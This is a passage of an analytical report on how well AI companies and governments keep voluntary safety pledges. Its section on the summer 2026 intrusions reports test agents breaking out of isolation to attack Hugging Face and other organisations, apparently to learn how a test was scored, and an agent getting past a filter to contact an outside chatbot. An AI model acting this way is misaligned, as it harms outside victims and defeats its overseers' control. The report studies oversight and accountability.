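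Mistral and Z.ai still had no published framework in June 2026, nearly sixteen months after the deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute is an American non-profit that campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI. Its president, Max Tegmark, said it had contacted Mistral "many, many times" without getting an answer to its survey, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. In Axios's *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Mistral, which releases its models for anyone to download and modify, said that its customers can build in the safety controls they need and that open models are a check on a few companies deciding in secret what is safe.

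Mistral has a fair argument against some of the index's criteria, but that argument doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published a safety framework, since the company already released open models when it signed at Seoul. Mistral has also signed the EU's code of practice, which requires signatories to give a framework to the EU's AI Office. It may therefore have an unpublished framework, but it promised at Seoul to publish one.

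### The White House pledges of 2023

The most carefully checked pledges are the eight voluntary commitments that sixteen companies made to the Biden administration between July 2023 and July 2024. These included attacking their own models to find weaknesses, protecting the models from theft and labelling AI-generated images. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 for evidence that it had met them.

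The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83% (25 of 30 points), and Apple scored lowest, with 13%. Apple had signed a year after the first group, so it had the least time to comply.

Companies did worst at securing model weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief would need to run the model. They averaged 17%, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. All sixteen reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, since these reports also advertise the product. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had a clear arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government. So companies did best where keeping the promise also helped sales, as the enforcement school would expect.

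A zero, however, means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Apart from a commitment to public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish proof of compliance, and some secrecy about security is sensible. A company could therefore score zero while guarding its model weights well, or earn a point for a detailed web page even if its staff were careless. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 76% of them before discussing the rest, so many of the judgements were close.

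High scores can also be misleading. The average score for labelling audio and images was 92%, but several companies got full marks because they made no models that produce either. Among the eight companies that did make such models, the average was 84%. Labelling accounts for four of the 30 indicators, so a company without these models could gain 13 percentage points without doing anything.

The study can't show that the pledges changed anyone's conduct, because it has no scores from before July 2023 and none for companies that didn't sign. OpenAI had already asked outside experts to attack GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined in September 2023. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group scored higher because its business practices already fitted the pledges better.

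### Later scorecards

Two later scorecards cover more recent conduct, but they don't measure quite the same thing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) used 65 weighted criteria to compare the twelve published frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

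These percentages rate what companies have promised, so a company could fully comply with a framework that scored 18%. The scores are low partly because older industries have had decades to develop their methods. But a framework that combined the best existing answer to each criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have promised much more without devising anything new. Seven of the twelve frameworks contained nothing useful about internal audits. Many used phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as important as a pause, which makes a breach hard to prove.

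The Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F. Every company except Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind failed the category on catastrophic risks from very advanced AI. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reported that Meta and xAI had also done very badly in that category in the previous round of grading.

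| Scorecard | Evidence up to | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | December 2024 | White House pledges with public evidence of conduct | Average 53%, range 13–83% |
| The Midas Project | February 2025 | Seoul pledge with published frameworks | Best grade B−, six F grades |
| Stelling and colleagues | 2025 | Frameworks with practice in other dangerous industries | Median 18%, range 8–34% |
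| Future of Life Institute | June 2026 | Policies and conduct with experts' view of adequate safety | Best grade C+, three F grades |

Each row of the table uses a different measure, so the scores do not show a decline from 53% to 18%. The institute's grades also depend on its reviewers, several of whom, Axios notes, are prominent critics of how companies handle the risks of advanced AI. Still, the rankings agree more than the scores do. Anthropic came first on three of the four scorecards and second on the other, so its lead probably does not come only from one panel's preferences.

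All four rely mainly on what companies choose to disclose. The Future of Life Institute found that almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety tests, and that Google DeepMind and OpenAI paid some of their outside testers. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. It is therefore much easier for an outsider to check whether a company has a framework than whether its staff follow it.

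### Late reports and narrow definitions

The first dispute was about access for government testers. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to let governments test models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of the four had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said that testing before release was a nice idea but very difficult to arrange. Later that year, the institute tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. This fits the managerial school, since the two companies kept the promise once both sides had worked out how to do it.

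Other disputes were about the meaning of terms such as "experimental" and "frontier". Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a short safety report about three weeks later. Google said the release had been experimental, although free users of its app could try the model within days. In August, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul pledge. Google replied that it was honouring the pledge and that outside testers, including the UK institute, had examined the model. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model.

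Neither Google nor OpenAI clearly broke the Seoul text, which sets no deadline for reports and covers only frontier models. But a report published after the public has started using a model comes too late to help anyone decide whether to release it. Both companies also had the staff to write one in time. In these cases, vague wording seems to have given them an excuse, which is not how the managerial school usually explains a breach.

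xAI's case is simpler. Its draft of February 2025 covered only future models and promised a final version within three months. The company missed that date and published the framework on 20 August. In the meantime it released Grok 4, one of the most capable models of the time, without a safety report. Its adviser Dan Hendrycks said that xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but outsiders could not see the results until August. Nobody had imposed the date on xAI, and missing it had no formal consequence.

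It is also unclear when a model counts as deployed. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers had finished their work on a model only after a period of broad use within the company. That testing was on time if deployment means release to customers, but late if it includes use by thousands of employees.

### Rewriting the promise to pause

A company can also change a promise it doesn't want to keep. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. In February 2026 it removed that promise from its framework. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that if only careful developers paused, less careful ones would set the pace. The new framework also added regular risk reports, with some outside review.

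The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, have weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own. OpenAI's framework of April 2025, for example, lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without similar safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the decision and keep its own protections stronger than the rival's. METR found that the frameworks of six of the original signatories, including these four, contain all the main elements of the Seoul pledge.

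Anthropic's argument has some force. A company that holds back alone will be tempted to give up its restraint, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Because everyone can foresee this, a promise to pause regardless of what others did may never have been fully believable. Anthropic also changed its framework openly, as the Seoul text requires.

The Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks exceed the threshold makes no exception for a company whose rivals are ahead. The companies can reply that they set their own thresholds and may measure risk against what is already on the market. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk this way could weaken standards across companies. If two companies take turns releasing models, and each allows 10% more risk than the other's last model, they will accept about 2.6 times the original risk after ten releases in total.

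Rewriting promises also weakens the deterrence condition. Suppose a company would lose 30 in sales by keeping a promise to pause, and 50 in trust by breaking it. It would keep the promise, unless it could publicly rewrite it at a loss of only 10. A severe penalty for breaches therefore achieves little when companies can easily revise their promises.

One of the institute's reviewers criticized Anthropic for the change, writing that its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet the same panel gave Anthropic's framework the best grade, a B−, because it was still more detailed than the others. This suggests that a leading company can give up an important promise and still rank above its peers.

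### The intrusions of summer 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its agents, AI models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. It had meant to keep them isolated, but between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, which later investigated, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack's main purpose seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

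Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, before anyone knew who was behind it. Four days later, OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Anadolu Agency reported that on 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. The earliest break-in was in April. Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September.

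These were serious failures, but it is hard to find a joint pledge that they clearly broke. The companies had promised at Seoul to test their models for dangerous capabilities, and the intrusions happened during such tests. They had also promised to protect their models from theft, but in this case the models attacked other people's computers. The general promise to develop AI responsibly covers the case but is too vague to establish what OpenAI should have done differently.

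OpenAI also had no written requirement of its own to notify any outside body of a serious incident, according to the survey it completed for the Future of Life Institute before the attack. The victim was the first to detect the attack. If the agents had broken into a company with weaker security, OpenAI might have learned of it much later, and the public might never have found out.

The companies then paused some of their work. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, its next model, had reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks, and stopped internal work on it that did not meet stricter controls. On 18 August it announced it had paused some of its training for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training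 for several weeks.

On 20 September an OpenAI agent got past a filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then said it would pause all other training and use of its most capable models with tools. The Associated Press linked this second pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. Later that month, according to Reuters, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

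OpenAI's framework probably influenced the company's actions in August. As quoted by METR, the framework requires safeguards during development, before any release, once a model reaches the critical level. OpenAI used that category and did roughly what the framework prescribes for it. A pledge can thus help after an accident, because staff who want to stop can point to an existing rule.

The framework explains the timing less well. OpenAI and Anthropic announced their pauses only after the intrusions had become public. No regulator had ordered the pauses, but American regulators were already making inquiries and the government had briefly restricted an Anthropic model in June, so both companies had reason to fear intervention. They also had commercial reasons to pause, since customers won't want an agent that may break into other companies' systems, and a victim can sue.

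Publicity and commercial interest therefore seem to best explain when the companies acted, and the frameworks seem to explain some of what they did. The September pause is the strongest evidence that other motives also mattered, because the filter incident did little harm and OpenAI could probably have kept it quiet. But the company was under close scrutiny by then, and a second attack on an outsider would have badly damaged it. The pledges would be better tested by a model that would sell well and work reliably for customers but could also help someone build a biological weapon. If a company held that model back while a rival released a similar one, a safety pledge would be a much more likely reason.

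The pauses also weaken one excuse for inaction, since a company can evidently stop some dangerous work for a few weeks without waiting for others to do the same. According to the Future of Life Institute, in the first half of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing AI development, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms everyone could verify. In August each paused part of its work without such an agreement. Short, partial pauses are much easier than a general halt, though, and OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September.

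On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same. Reputation theory predicts this kind of promise after a visible failure. If the evaluators can publish their findings, the promise would be easier to check than most earlier ones.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an accord on internal controls and outside audits with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI. The accord is an American pledge, so it doesn't bind developers in China or Europe, and it contains no penalties. Amazon and Microsoft are not signatories, though they signed at Seoul.

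The accord became more specific on 3 December, when officials and the companies agreed on dates, as CNA (2026) reported from a White House statement:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to set up an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It is also to announce how it will introduce internal controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls in place. It "will aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet by then to review whether it is complying with the accord.

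One purpose of the controls is to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That describes the summer's intrusions much better than anything in the Seoul text, so the companies and the government seem to have learned from the intrusions. The dates are also an improvement, because a missed date is harder to excuse than a report with little detail.

However, each company will choose and pay its own auditor, and the directors who review compliance sit on the board of the company they are judging. The accord may raise the chance of detecting a breach, but it does nothing to ensure that a penalty follows. None of the reported dates is for publishing the audit results. By February 2027 outsiders should be able to tell whether all six companies have hired auditors, but they may not learn what the auditors found.

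## How governments have kept and enforced AI commitments

Governments asked for most of the companies' pledges, and since 2023 they have also made promises to one another. They have agreed to define unacceptable risks, share test results, keep humans in charge of weapons and warn each other of accidents. Almost none of this is legally binding, and the one AI treaty has not entered into force.

| Instrument | Date | Parties | Legal force | Monitoring | Penalty |
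|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 Hiroshima code of conduct | October 2023 | G7 governments, for companies to adopt | Voluntary | Companies' own reports since 2025 | None |
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Non-binding | None | None |
| US-led declaration on military AI | 2023 | More than 50 countries, not China | Non-binding | None | None |
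| Seoul ministerial statement | May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, not China | Non-binding | None | None |
| Seoul blueprint on military AI | September 2024 | About 60 countries, not China | Non-binding | None | None |
| Council of Europe convention | Opened September 2024 | 21 signatories, one ratification | Treaty, not yet in force | Members' reports, once in force | None |
| Paris summit statement | February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China but not the US or UK | Non-binding | None | None |
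| A Coruña declaration on military AI | February 2026 | 35 countries, not the US or China | Non-binding | None | None |
| New Delhi summit declaration | February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the US, UK and China | Non-binding | None | None |
| Paris Declaration on AI safety and security | November 2026 | Nine governments and nine companies | Non-binding | None | None |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | Developers that sell in the EU | Binding | European Commission | Fines up to 3% of worldwide revenue, or withdrawal from the market |

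Of the texts signed at the AI summits, the one with the most signatories required the least of them. Poirier and Hoffman suspected that negotiators in large forums weaken a treaty until every country can accept it, and the summits may be an example. But each host also chose a different focus. Britain built its summit around catastrophic risks, while France stressed investment and India stressed access for poorer countries.

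### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments followed up on some of what they discussed at Bletchley Park in November 2023. They commissioned a scientific report on AI risks, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and its full editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026. Britain, the United States, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Singapore set up institutes to test advanced models, which formed a network in November 2024. These steps were only partly a result of the Bletchley Declaration, because Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, had announced the British institute a week before the summit.

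Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. Their network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. All three dropped the word "safety" from their names, reflecting a shift towards national security and technical standards. But the British institute still tests frontier models before release, so a new name is weak evidence that a government has stopped its safety work.

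In the Seoul ministerial statement of May 2024, ministers made a harder promise to try to identify the level at which a frontier model's risks become severe, and to have proposals ready for the Paris summit in February 2025. The summit produced no such thresholds. Companies did better with the safety frameworks that governments had asked them to publish by the same deadline. About half had published something by then.

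The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris summit's statement, and neither suffered any visible consequence. Vice-President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could kill the AI industry. The British government said the text lacked practical detail on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

A year later, both signed the New Delhi declaration, which was voluntary and mostly about spreading AI's benefits. At the same summit, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. The American signature is little evidence of what the government would do if a rule were inconvenient.

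The G7's Hiroshima code of conduct has a reporting scheme. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, began collecting companies' answers to a questionnaire in February 2025, and twenty organisations filed reports in the first round. The OECD publishes the answers without checking whether they are true. Publishing them makes companies easier to compare, but companies can choose not to take part.

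Support for declarations on military AI has fallen. About 60 countries backed a "blueprint for action" on responsible military AI in Seoul in September 2024. At the next conference, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration. The United States had backed the Seoul text but did not sign the A Coruña declaration, and China backed neither.

Governments have also dropped or delayed promises at home. President Biden had ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, and Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office in January 2025. In July 2024 Britain's new government said it would seek legislation for the most powerful models, but its AI update of September 2026 listed no such bill. Both countries had signed at Bletchley and Seoul, but nothing in either text required a law, so neither country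 was in breach.

### The Paris Declaration of November 2026

The newest text addresses the summer's failures more directly. Developers promised to build mechanisms that can shut a model down "during training and internal use", according to the copy on Government.nl. That wording avoids the dispute over when a model counts as deployed. Governments, researchers and developers also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. The signatories include OpenAI and Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked in July.

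The signatories promised less on reporting accidents. They recognised the value of stronger arrangements and agreed to explore whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help. The declaration sets no deadline for any of its commitments. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against its contents, but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up.

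Another weakness is that the declaration relies on safety standards and oversight by "competent national authorities", but Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it and the US government did not. A British or French institute can test an American model if the company agrees, but it has no power over what the company does in California. The repository will be the easiest promise to check. If no comparable test results have appeared by the end of 2027, the signatories will have failed to do something that requires little effort.

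### What the United States and China have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but no second round followed under Biden. That November, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The promise was valuable as a signal but probably easy to keep, since neither government is known to have wanted an AI system to launch its missiles. The two governments also cannot check each other's command systems.

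Official talks on AI then stopped for well over a year. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that the two governments agreed to resume them when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026 but did not formalise the arrangement until September. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met China's vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. China's commerce ministry counts the meeting as the first AI dialogue and says it took place within the regular trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

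A few days later, Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold the next exchange in November. The two governments described the outcome in similar terms but left much of it unspecified. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor who asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model or a market crash, and who would answer on each side.

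In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, 玉渊谭天, a commentary outlet linked to Chinese state television, expected the November AI talks between China and the United States to cover which incidents each side must report, how quickly, and what should happen if it failed to do so. Consequences for failing to report would be new, because no AI agreement between the two countries has a consequence for breaking it.

It is not clear whether those talks took place. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave the date as 27 November. Neither government appears to have announced a result by early December, although they could have met without publicity. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

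**Human control of military AI**

After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions made with AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him saying in a single sentence that humans should take part in "any military decisions" and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". These are different rules, because a warship's gun that fires automatically at an incoming missile would break the first but probably not the second.

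No written statement from the talks includes the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI.) Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives the Chinese version, in which Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI always stays under human control. The Chinese foreign ministry's account did not mention limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz. China could therefore deny having accepted the rule that Bessent described, and nobody could prove otherwise from the published record.

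**The record of earlier hotlines**

Previous direct lines between the United States and China often failed when needed. In 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed China's embassy in Belgrade, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts, according to Lim and Kok (2026) in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. In August 2022, Beijing suspended a military hotline because the American politician Nancy Pelosi had visited Taiwan. In November 2023, the two sides agreed to restore it, but they used it little, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*.

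A communication line that one side cuts off to punish the other is least available when tension is high. The AI channel could also be cut off, particularly because it grew out of trade talks and a trade dispute might interrupt both. Military contacts have improved in recent months, with crisis-communication talks in Washington in early November. But a memorandum on preventing accidents was still unfinished that month, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

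### Would a pact need trust?

A common American objection to any AI pact is that the United States would keep it while China cheated in secret. Trump has made a related argument, that regulating AI would help China overtake the United States, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). Better inspection could answer the first objection, but Trump's argument is about domestic rules and would apply even if China's conduct were completely visible.

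Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, accepts that perfect verification is impossible and that each government would wonder whether the other's laboratories were continuing in secret. She proposes that the two governments agree in advance on warning signs instead of negotiating a general speed limit. The signs might include a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, or an unusual jump in computing power. If they appeared faster than safeguards could keep up, both countries would slow or pause specified kinds of work. Her scheme requires only that cheating be likely enough to be found, and damaging enough to the cheater, that complying is the better choice.

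The deterrence condition applies here too, and it makes the objection more precise. We need to know roughly how many Chinese violations inspectors would catch and what would follow, but not whether they could catch every one. Some of Wagman's warning signs are much easier to detect than others. A surge in computing power leaves traces in chip purchases and electricity use, while the share of research done by AI is known mainly to the company itself.

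Wagman once chaired a risk group at the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. The standards are not legally binding, but members review each other's controls and the FATF publishes lists of countries that fall short. Banks treat those countries as riskier, which has pushed many governments to change their laws. The FATF has more trouble with powerful states. It suspended Russia's membership in 2023 because of the war in Ukraine, but resisted Ukraine's requests to put Russia on its blacklist. An AI pact would have to restrain the two most powerful states, and it would have no equivalent of the banks to penalize them for falling short.

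The incident channel requires much less of both sides. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that it doesn't depend on trust, only on an acknowledgement that both countries are vulnerable. He is right to treat it differently from a slowdown, because a government that reports an accident may protect itself from retaliation, while one that slows down loses ground if its rival cheats.

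Suppose an AI agent from one country accidentally damages another country's power grid. If the victim traces the damage without having been warned, there is a 20% chance that it retaliates, which would do 100 units of harm to the first country. A warning would cut that chance to 5%, but the embarrassment of admitting the accident would add 10 units of harm. If the victim is certain to trace the damage, the expected harm is 20 from silence and 15 from a warning, so the government gives the warning. If the victim would trace it only half the time, the expected harm from silence falls to 10, and the government says nothing. A warning channel can therefore work without trust for accidents that the other side would trace anyway, but it would probably miss many of the rest.

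Inspectors also have little to verify yet. The technology analyst Poe Zhao told the Indian Express that Chinese regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms behind an AI service offered to the public, and that some checks come before launch. But the document that covers models escaping from test environments or deceiving their evaluators is only guidance, and it gives outside evaluators no right to follow a model's training. The United States has no federal law requiring such access either. Even with full access to a Chinese laboratory, an American inspector could find dangerous work that broke no rule.

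### The EU AI Act

The European Union has gone furthest in attaching penalties to duties that are voluntary elsewhere. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most capable models must also test them for serious risks, reduce those risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ elementary calculations.

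The European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through experts, and order a developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market. The maximum fine for a developer of general-purpose models is €15 million or 3% of its worldwide revenue in the previous year, whichever is higher. (The better-known maximum of 7% applies to banned uses of AI, such as certain kinds of manipulation.)

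Most leading American developers have signed a code of practice that explains how to comply with the act. Meta refused to sign, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign the code must still obey the act, whereas the Seoul pledge applies only to companies that signed it.

A fine of 3% of the previous year's revenue may not be much for a fast-growing company. Suppose a developer earned €20 billion last year and €40 billion this year. Its maximum fine is €600 million, or 1.5% of this year's revenue. If releasing a model early would bring in €900 million, the fine would not deter the developer even if it were sure to be imposed. The Commission's power to have the model withdrawn from the market is a stronger threat. If the developer earned a fifth of its current revenue in Europe, it would lose €600 million of sales there in about four weeks. But European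 customers would also lose the model, so the Commission may hesitate to use that power.

No fine against a developer under these rules appears to have become public in the first four months. This is weak evidence of how strict the Commission will be, because it must set out its case and hear the company before imposing a fine. Under another law, the Digital Services Act, it opened formal proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million in December 2025. In two years, an AI developer would probably have replaced the model under investigation several times.

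OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face about three weeks before the Commission's powers began. The duty to report serious incidents already existed, but it is unclear whether the act fully covers internal tests of unreleased models, or whether the Commission could fine a company for something that happened before August. A similar attack today would be a better test of the act.

The EU has shown that legislators can rewrite binding rules much as companies rewrite their frameworks. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. The rules had been due to take effect that August and will now apply from December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review. The EU did not change the timetable for general-purpose models. The advantage of law is that changing it took a public vote, whereas a company can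 change its framework quickly without one.

### Inquiries in the United States

The United States has no equivalent act, but its regulators can use older laws. On 30 September 2026 an official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so the attack can't have prompted it. The inquiry does not appear to have led to a penalty so far. Senator Josh Hawley opened a separate investigation of the attack in September.

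The FTC could make a voluntary pledge enforceable. American law forbids companies to deceive their customers, so a company that advertises a safety test it doesn't carry out may be breaking the law even though nobody required the test. The FTC has long used this power against companies that break their own privacy policies. It usually obtains an order first and seeks heavy penalties only if the company violates that order. Facebook, for example, agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 after allegedly violating a 2012 order.

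The FTC can more easily prove that a company broke a promise to finish testing before release than a promise that it "may consider" a pause. Companies that fear deception cases therefore have a perverse incentive to keep their promises vague or make none.

California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, partly avoids this problem. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. In February The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model without the safeguards its framework required. OpenAI denied this, and no penalty appears to have followed. A $1 million fine would affect a company of OpenAI's size mainly through the publicity.

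Washington also pressures developers in less formal ways. The Trump administration reviews some models before release under an arrangement that the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* calls "strident" and only nominally voluntary. After the government briefly restricted an Anthropic model in June, companies had reason to think that refusing a review would hurt them. This pressure may influence them more than any international text does, but it depends on what the administration wants at the time. Companies can't tell in advance what conduct would bring a restriction, and other countries have no say in these decisions.

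### Why chip controls don't enforce a safety rule

American export controls, which have restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022, are the largest burden any government imposes on foreign AI development. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the United States extended the controls to stop Chinese companies from renting these chips in other countries. The rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

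These controls cannot deter unsafe development, because a threat works only if breaking the rule makes the penalty more likely. A Chinese laboratory that tested every model would face the same restrictions as one that tested none, so even severe restrictions give it no reason to test.

The United States has also not offered to lift the controls in return for safer conduct. Trump suggested China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. For now, the best chip China can buy under licence is the H200. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own chips, and that China was probably many years behind. The threat to withhold American chips will also weaken if China learns to do without them.

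Other American measures target alleged copying and theft. In September three government agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by collecting their output, and Lim and Kok report that China called the charge groundless. The Treasury later imposed sanctions on a Chinese AI start-up over alleged theft of trade secrets. China's commerce ministry said the sanctions had no factual basis and called the new computing rules an attempt to suppress Chinese AI, according to World Journal's *美政府示警投資風險*. A company could respond to these penalties by copying less and still train its next model without any safety tests.

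The controls may still make AI safer in another way. If powerful models are dangerous, slowing one country's progress towards them delays some of the danger. But denying China chips doesn't enforce a commitment, and China can reply that the United States is racing to build the same technology. Dario Amodei's essay on pacing AI development also called for continued limits on chip sales to China. ABC News reported that China's state-run *Global Times* called it a "Cold War playbook". When a proposal for restraint also protects an American lead, Chinese officials can't easily tell how much of it is about safety.

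The United States could use chips to enforce safety commitments by making access to them depend on conduct. Suppose a laboratory loses 100 from its lack of chips and gains 5 by skipping its safety tests. If the United States restored half the chips to laboratories whose tests outside evaluators could confirm, and withdrew them after any breach, a laboratory that skipped its tests would risk 50 to gain 5. Even if evaluators caught only one breach in five, its expected loss would be 10, so it would still have good reason to test. But the United States would have to give up part of its lead and keep its side of the bargain after a change of president. American officials have shown little interest in this exchange, and the American withdrawal from the Iran deal would make Beijing doubt the offer.

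### Has any government paid a price?

No government appears to have faced noticeable consequences for ignoring an international AI norm. The United States and Britain drew some criticism for refusing to sign in Paris in 2025, but other countries welcomed both at the next summit. The ministers who promised risk thresholds at Seoul did not have to explain why they had none. Twenty governments and organisations have signed the Council of Europe's convention but not ratified it, and they have no deadline for doing so.

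Mostly, nobody could have punished these governments, because they broke no clear rule. The texts rarely set specific obligations with deadlines, and no body has the authority to rule that a government has breached them. The countries whose cooperation matters most, the United States and China, are also the hardest to punish. A government that wanted to penalise the United States for dropping its reporting rules would have had to give up American models or chips, or accept American retaliation.

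Miller's research on nuclear sanctions suggests that penalties may be absent because the threat of them worked. That could explain compliance only with the EU's law, since none of the other instruments threatens penalties. When governments have kept their AI promises, they probably did so because the promises were easy to keep, useful or already part of their plans.

A European government could be the first to be fined for breaking an AI commitment. The AI Act gave member states until August 2025 to name the authorities that would enforce its rules, and many missed the deadline. The Commission can take them to the EU's Court of Justice, which can eventually impose fines. Such a fine would be for failing to name a regulator rather than for a dangerous model, but the government would already have agreed to obey the court that imposed it.

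## Whether overlapping commitments add or reduce credibility

OpenAI has promised some form of risk assessment or outside testing in the 2023 White House commitments, the Seoul pledge, the EU's code of practice and the Paris Declaration. The later promises may have added nothing if OpenAI would have kept the first one anyway, and if it was willing to break the first, it may break the others too. A further commitment can help if it adds someone who would notice or respond to a breach. It can also do harm by letting a company point to a promise that is easier to keep.

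### What a further commitment can add

International rules often overlap without any agreed order of priority, which *The Politics of International Regime Complexity* (Alter and Meunier, 2007) calls regime complexity. A study in that collection, by the political scientist Judith Kelley, covers election observers, who, like AI evaluators, usually need an invitation from those they judge. Major organisations observed 385 elections between 1975 and 2004, and more than one was present at about half of them. Observers are harder to dismiss when they agree. After Ukraine's 2004 presidential election, most missions declared the vote fraudulent, which added to the pressure for the rerun that changed the government.

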